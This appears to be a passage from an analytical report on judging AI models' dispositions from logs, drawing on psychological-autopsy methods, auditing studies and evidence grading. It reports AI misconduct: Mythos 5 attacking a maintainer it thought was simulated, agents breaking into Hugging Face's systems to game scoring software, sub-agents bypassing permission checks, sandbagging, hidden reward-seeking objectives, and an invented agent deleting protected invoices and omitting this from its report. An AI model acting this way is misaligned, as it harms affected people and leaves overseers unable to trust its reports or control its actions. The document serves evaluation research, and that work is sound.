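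Real use is a better check, but models sometimes think that real work is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model has written that nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that does harm only when it thinks the target is fake is safe only if it can tell fake targets from real ones, and Mythos 5 could not reliably do so.

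### Continuing from another model's words

Evaluators often need to give a model text that it didn't write and present it as the model's own. This text is called a prefill. They may want to know whether the model would continue an attack that it would never start, as AISI did in its earlier study of sabotage, or how a new model would have acted in an old incident. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it didn't write the words attributed to it.

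A replay can mislead whether or not the model can tell that the earlier text was inserted. If it can tell, it may reject the earlier conduct as not its own, so that the test shows how it treats someone else's misconduct. It may also realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If it can't tell, it may follow the earlier text for consistency and do things that it would not have started.

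There is some reason to expect that a model can recognize its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, reports that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries of news articles from those of other models and people about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But that experiment asked an old model directly about short texts. A model working on a long task isn't asked who wrote the earlier steps, and it may have little reason to check.

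A model may also recognise from style alone that the earlier steps are not its own, because they are shorter than its usual steps, use different formatting or contain a phrase it never uses. An evaluator could test for this by rewriting the text in the model's usual style while keeping the decisions the same. If the model can no longer tell the difference, it was relying on style. If it still can, it may be recognising that it would not have made those decisions, which is much harder to disguise.

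AISI's use of summaries may reduce the problem, because a summary contains less of the original model's style than a full transcript does, but it doesn't remove it. The summary in the incident replays described Mythos 5's plans, accounts and half-finished attack, and every other model had to take these over as its own. A fairer comparison between models starts each one from the beginning, as AISI's 100 scenarios very nearly did, but learning what one model would do next in a particular incident requires that model's own log.

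### People who have only the log

AISI could run its replays because Anthropic cooperated. AISI had the full reasoning of every model it tested and could switch off the cyber filters. Even so, only a few researchers at the two organisations could read the uncensored transcripts, partly because they contain details of real people. METR arranged with AISI to carry out an independent review. Most other researchers have to work from published excerpts.

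An outsider who pays for access to a model can try the same prompts, but filters may block the behaviour, and the developer may supply only a summary of the model's reasoning. These summaries can be misleading. When AISI ran its replays with summarised reasoning, 15 to 45 percent of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the model that wrote the summaries, not the model doing the work. A similar refusal appeared in the log of the original incident, so someone with only that log could have concluded that Mythos 5 had objected to the attack while carrying it out.

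Courts are likely to be in a worse position. Suppose a software maintainer sues over an attack by an AI agent, and the case comes to trial three years later. By then, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and the evaluator may not have kept the exact software around it. A judge can order a company to hand over a model for replay only if the company still has it. A business whose agent deleted its database has a similar problem if the provider has since updated the model under the same name, because repeating the prompt would test a different model.

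These people use the log as a coroner uses a diary and a medical file. They also need to know how often people reading such records reach the right answer.

### Testing readers on known cases

Suicide researchers tested informants by asking them about living people and checking their answers against those people's own. AI researchers can go further because they can train a disposition into a model and then ask auditors to find it.

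In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their flaws. For instance, it was trained on text claiming that these systems score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and it would add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

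AI auditors have done less well on the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues report that an AI investigator found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. The figure rose to 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. The auditors were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

An auditor's success also depends on how researchers created the disposition. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models don't admit to when asked. Auditors found the behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from documents than in those that had learned them from examples of the behaviour. An auditor's success rate on one set of models may therefore be a poor guide to success on another, much as informants who agree well with healthy volunteers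 may agree poorly with psychiatric outpatients.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) included a test of false alarms. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Observing behaviour alone failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training restored the full abilities of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore wrongly accuse some honest models.

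The auditors in all four studies could question or run the model, so their results don't show how well someone can judge a model from its logs alone. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. Researchers told agents to carry out a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one, and AI monitors read the logs. The best monitor had an AUC of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. But this score measures how well the monitor detected harmful acts. The agents were following instructions, so the logs contained no disposition to sabotage for it to find.

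To test properly how well dispositions can be read from a log, researchers would give people and AI judges a single log and ask them to predict what the model would do under changed conditions. They would then run the model under those conditions and count the correct predictions. Karvonen and colleagues did something like this for ordinary prompts, and AISI now has the material to do it for a serious incident. Judges could read Mythos 5's log from July, with its repeated statements that the maintainer was a planted persona, and predict whether the model would stop on learning that the maintainer was a real person. Anyone who took those statements at face value would predict that it would stop, and would be wrong in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications.

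## What a report based on logs may claim

Until someone runs that test, nobody will know how often people judge a model's disposition correctly from a log, but evaluators have to publish reports in the meantime. Suicide researchers have worked under the same uncertainty for decades. They responded by adopting safeguards against particular errors and checking whether their colleagues' studies had used them.

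### Safeguards and a checklist

Each of the usual safeguards reduces one kind of error but leaves a related one in place. All of them have equivalents for logs.

| Safeguard in autopsy studies | Error it reduces | Error it leaves | Equivalent for logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Treating an ordinary rate of illness as a cause of suicide | Grief and hindsight, which affect accounts of the suicides more | The same task given to other models |
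| Several informants | Gaps in what one person saw | Mistakes that the informants share | Several judges, a human reader and network records |
| Raters who do not know the outcome | The raters' hindsight | Hindsight in the informant's account | Logs cut off before the harmful step and mixed with harmless ones |
| Standard interviews | Leading questions and differences between interviewers | Questions that the informant cannot answer | One published prompt and scoring rule |

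A team can adopt one safeguard without the others, so readers need a way to compare studies. *Introducing the psychological autopsy methodology checklist*, by Conner, Chapman and colleagues, lists 16 items for assessing autopsy studies with a control group. The items cover how fully a study reports its methods, whether its results apply to people outside the sample, whether bias could explain them, and whether the sample was large enough. Independent raters who used the checklist on 26 studies from several countries agreed on 86.5 percent of their ratings, with a kappa of 0.71.

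The internal consistency of the checklist was low, with a coefficient alpha of 0.56. Alpha measures how far the items go up and down together. For k items of similar spread, with an average correlation of r between them:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 16 items, an alpha of 0.56 means an average correlation between items of only about 0.07. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7 before they add items up and treat the total as a measure of one thing. Conner and colleagues therefore warn that the total may be a poor summary of a study's quality. A study with blind raters but too few subjects could get the same total as one with plenty of subjects but raters who weren't blind.

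This is not a fault in the individual items, because a team can hide the outcome from its raters without recruiting more people, so there is little reason for the items to correlate. But a reader who wants to know whether hindsight could explain a result has to check the item on hindsight rather than the total score, and a reviewer who excludes every study below a certain total may discard good evidence. A single quality grade for AI evaluations would probably have the same problems.

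The checklist also applies only to studies of groups. Most AI incident reports concern one event, as a coroner's inquiry does, so they need a different kind of rule.

### Separating what happened from why

Gupta and colleagues propose such a rule. They borrow from medicine the idea of grading evidence, but grade it by what it allows a researcher to claim, not by how sophisticated the experiment was.

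- Behavioural evidence concerns what a model does. It supports a statement of the form "under these conditions, and according to this judge, the behaviour occurs at this rate".
- Functional evidence concerns what the behaviour leads to. Researchers have to show that it reliably causes some harm in a realistic setting, even when they vary the wording, the users and the circumstances. If the harm is that people end up misled, the researchers usually have to test people as well as LLM judges.
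- Causal-mechanistic evidence concerns why the behaviour happens. Researchers have to change the suspected cause and test rival explanations. The cause may be an instruction, the software around the model, something in its training or something inside the model.

Researchers don't have to work through these levels in order. For example, they can establish a narrow cause without showing that the behaviour does any harm. But words such as "deceive" imply a cause, and Gupta and colleagues think researchers often use them with only behavioural evidence. They advise readers to treat such a claim as unsupported and reduce it to a description of what the model did.

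This scheme assumes that the model was the one that acted, which is reasonable in a laboratory. Outside the laboratory that can be uncertain, so Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence in it separately. In one of their cases, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, after the volunteer rejected the agent's proposed change. They have low confidence that an autonomous agent was responsible, because the agent had a human operator who was anonymous at first.

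The opposite pattern, in which the actor is clearer than the cause, is more common. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody disputes that the agents did it, but the explanations differ. Hugging Face's investigators thought that an agent had tried to cheat on a test by looking for the answers in those systems. METR found that the agents had mostly joined in out of curiosity about the scoring software, which they hoped to trick. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the right answer but wrote that the scoring software also required a particular method, though it did not check the method. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the actor a rating of high and the cause a rating of medium.

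Gupta and colleagues require an intervention to establish the cause, while Lemieux and Abouzeid also accept independent corroboration. The stricter rule seems better for logs. Even if all three organisations had given the same explanation, they would have based it on overlapping records and could have shared a mistake.

### The deleted invoices

Suppose a company has an agent tidy its customer database. The user tells it to remove duplicate contacts and leave the archived invoices alone. Six hours later, 4,000 archived invoices are missing. The log contains a command that deletes them, a line of reasoning in which the agent calls them "stale duplicates", and a final message to the user that mentions only the duplicate contacts.

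An evaluator who has only the log can write that the agent received an instruction to leave the invoices alone, later ran a command that deleted 4,000 of them, and did not mention the deletion in its final message. This is behavioural evidence from a single run, so it shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

To rate the actor, the evaluator should also check a source outside the log, the database's own record of commands. It should show that this command came from the agent's account at the right time and that no other program was using that account. Lemieux and Abouzeid include a similar real case, in which an Anthropic employee's agent started several sub-agents with outdated instructions that bypassed permission checks, and one of them deleted other jobs, probably by accident. They rate the actor medium and the cause low. In the invented case, a match between the two records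 would justify a high rating for the actor. The cause would still be rated low, because "stale duplicates" is only the agent's own explanation.

A careful reader may find that, after four hours, the software replaced the early part of the log with a summary that left out the instruction about the invoices. The agent had received the instruction, but the instruction was no longer in the text the model was reading when the agent ran the command. Someone who searched the log for the instruction and then for the deletion would find both and could easily conclude that the agent had disobeyed.

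The evaluator needs comparison runs to say how often this happens. Suppose the agent does the whole task 200 times on copies of the database and deletes archived invoices in 6 runs. The rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 6 percent. Giving the same task to other models would show whether this agent is unusual. To support a functional claim, for example that customers lose records without finding out, the evaluator would need to vary the databases and the wording of the requests. The evaluator would also have to show the agent's final messages to people and count how many realised that invoices were missing.

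To find the cause, the evaluator has to replay the run. Suppose the evaluator restarts the agent 50 times from just before the deletion, and it deletes the invoices in 35 of the replays. When the evaluator puts the missing instruction back into the summary, the agent deletes them in only 2 of 50. The lost instruction is then a well-supported cause, and the developer should start by repairing the software that writes the summaries. If the agent had still deleted the invoices in 34 of 50 replays, the evaluator could have ruled out the lost instruction as the main cause. That would not have shown that the agent disregards orders, because it may not have realised that a table called "inv_old" was the archive. The evaluator could test this by renaming the table and running the replays again.

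The rate of 35 in 50, or 70 percent, applies only to runs started from a point the agent seldom reaches. A report that gave this figure without stating the starting point would make the agent look more than twenty times as destructive as it was in complete runs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Level | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted invoices in this run | The log and the database's own records | Behavioural | Low |
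| It does so in about 3 percent of runs | Complete runs of the same task | Behavioural | Low |
| Customers lose records without finding out | Varied tasks and human readers | Functional | Low |
| It deleted them because the summary had dropped the instruction | Replays with the instruction restored | Causal | High |
| It disregards instructions that obstruct its task | Replays with many instructions and tasks, and tests of rival explanations | Causal | High, if the rivals fail |

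A claim about what happens inside the model requires still more evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which Arditi and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to make several openly available models refuse harmful requests. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing these requests but did about as well as before on general tests. In the invoice case, a researcher might find a pattern that appears whenever the agent handles protected records. This would only be a correlation until the researcher suppressed the pattern and the number of deletions changed as predicted, with the agent's other abilities intact. That test requires access to the model's internals, which a customer with only the log does not have.

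### When the claim is that a model is safe

Developers also use evidence from logs to argue that their models are not dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this through a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The Next Web reported that the company had rated it very low in February.

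In October, METR published a review of this argument in which Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk as of July was probably low. They reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In the detective's terms that Delaney and colleagues use, METR relied mostly on the models' lack of means and much less on evidence about their motives. Such a judgement is weak evidence of what a model is disposed to do, and it may no longer hold once Anthropic trains a more capable one. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities among the limitations of its argument.

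On disposition, Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This matters because the weight of a clean result depends on how often an assessment clears misaligned models, which the result itself does not show. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being seriously misaligned, and an alignment assessment clears 95 percent of sound models. If it also clears 60 percent of misaligned ones, perhaps because they behave well when they detect signs of a test, then by Bayes' rule a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10 to about 7 percent. If it clears just 5 percent of misaligned models, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent.

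METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR used the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than even a careful outsider would have concluded from the public version.

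In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low. METR found several of the supporting claims weak, however, and relied partly on the model's uneventful deployment. An early version of that model had broken into an outside system in January, but nobody discovered this until August. The break-in happened during a test, not in ordinary use, so it doesn't refute METR's argument. But it shows that a clean record is weak evidence without a thorough search, so a report that finds no incidents should state which logs were searched and how.

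Reviewers given more access may still disagree with the developer. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

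The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that checking companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators. The Hugging Face report has an appendix on its methods but leaves out the prompts. The omission matters if METR relied on LLM judges, since a judge's verdict can depend on how the question is worded.

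### Warnings that cannot wait

Strong evidence takes time to gather, and a dangerous model may do harm in the meantime. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions, and they suggest which level of evidence suits which decision. Behavioural evidence is enough for closer monitoring, further investigation or a note in a model's published documentation. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's release or for regulation. Causal evidence is appropriate when a developer argues that a model will remain safe in new conditions.

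As a fixed rule this would be too strict, because nobody can show that a behaviour reliably causes a catastrophe before the first one happens. But Gupta and colleagues present these pairings only as a guide, and add that the right threshold also depends on the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. If F is the cost of a needless precaution, M is the cost of the harm that the precaution would have prevented, and p is the probability of that harm, then acting is worthwhile when:

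p > F / (F + M)

Suppose losing another batch of invoices would cost the company £400,000. Removing the agent's permission to delete records costs £2,000 in extra work, so it is worthwhile if the chance of another loss is above about 0.5 percent. Replacing the agent costs £100,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 25 percent. An evaluator who estimates the chance at 5 percent should recommend removing the permission but keeping the agent, and can do so on the first day, without knowing why the agent deleted anything.

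The law already requires some early reports. As Delaney and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on severity. Anthropic took about six weeks to reach its second explanation of its models' break-ins. A developer can meet these deadlines by reporting what happened and which system did it, and leaving the cause open. Anthropic was right to publish its first account within a week, but it could have left out the explanation it later withdrew.

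Careful wording attracts less attention than dramatic wording. Few legislators will keep reading after "deleted protected records in 3 percent of runs", while "the AI disobeyed and covered it up" would make the news. Gupta and colleagues accept that words such as "deception" are useful for explaining risks to policymakers, and ask only that each study define them. A study might define "deception" as a false statement that earns the model a higher reward, made when the model has access to the correct information. Many readers will skip the definition, but those who want to check the claim can use it.

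Strict standards do the most damage when people apply them only to bad news. A developer could demand causal proof before admitting that its model is misaligned, then declare the model sound based on a few logs. Anthropic came close to this in a letter to Congress, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions among a critic's complaints about the company. The letter described the break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Blaming the misconfiguration is as much a causal claim as blaming the model, and it needs the same kind of evidence. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.
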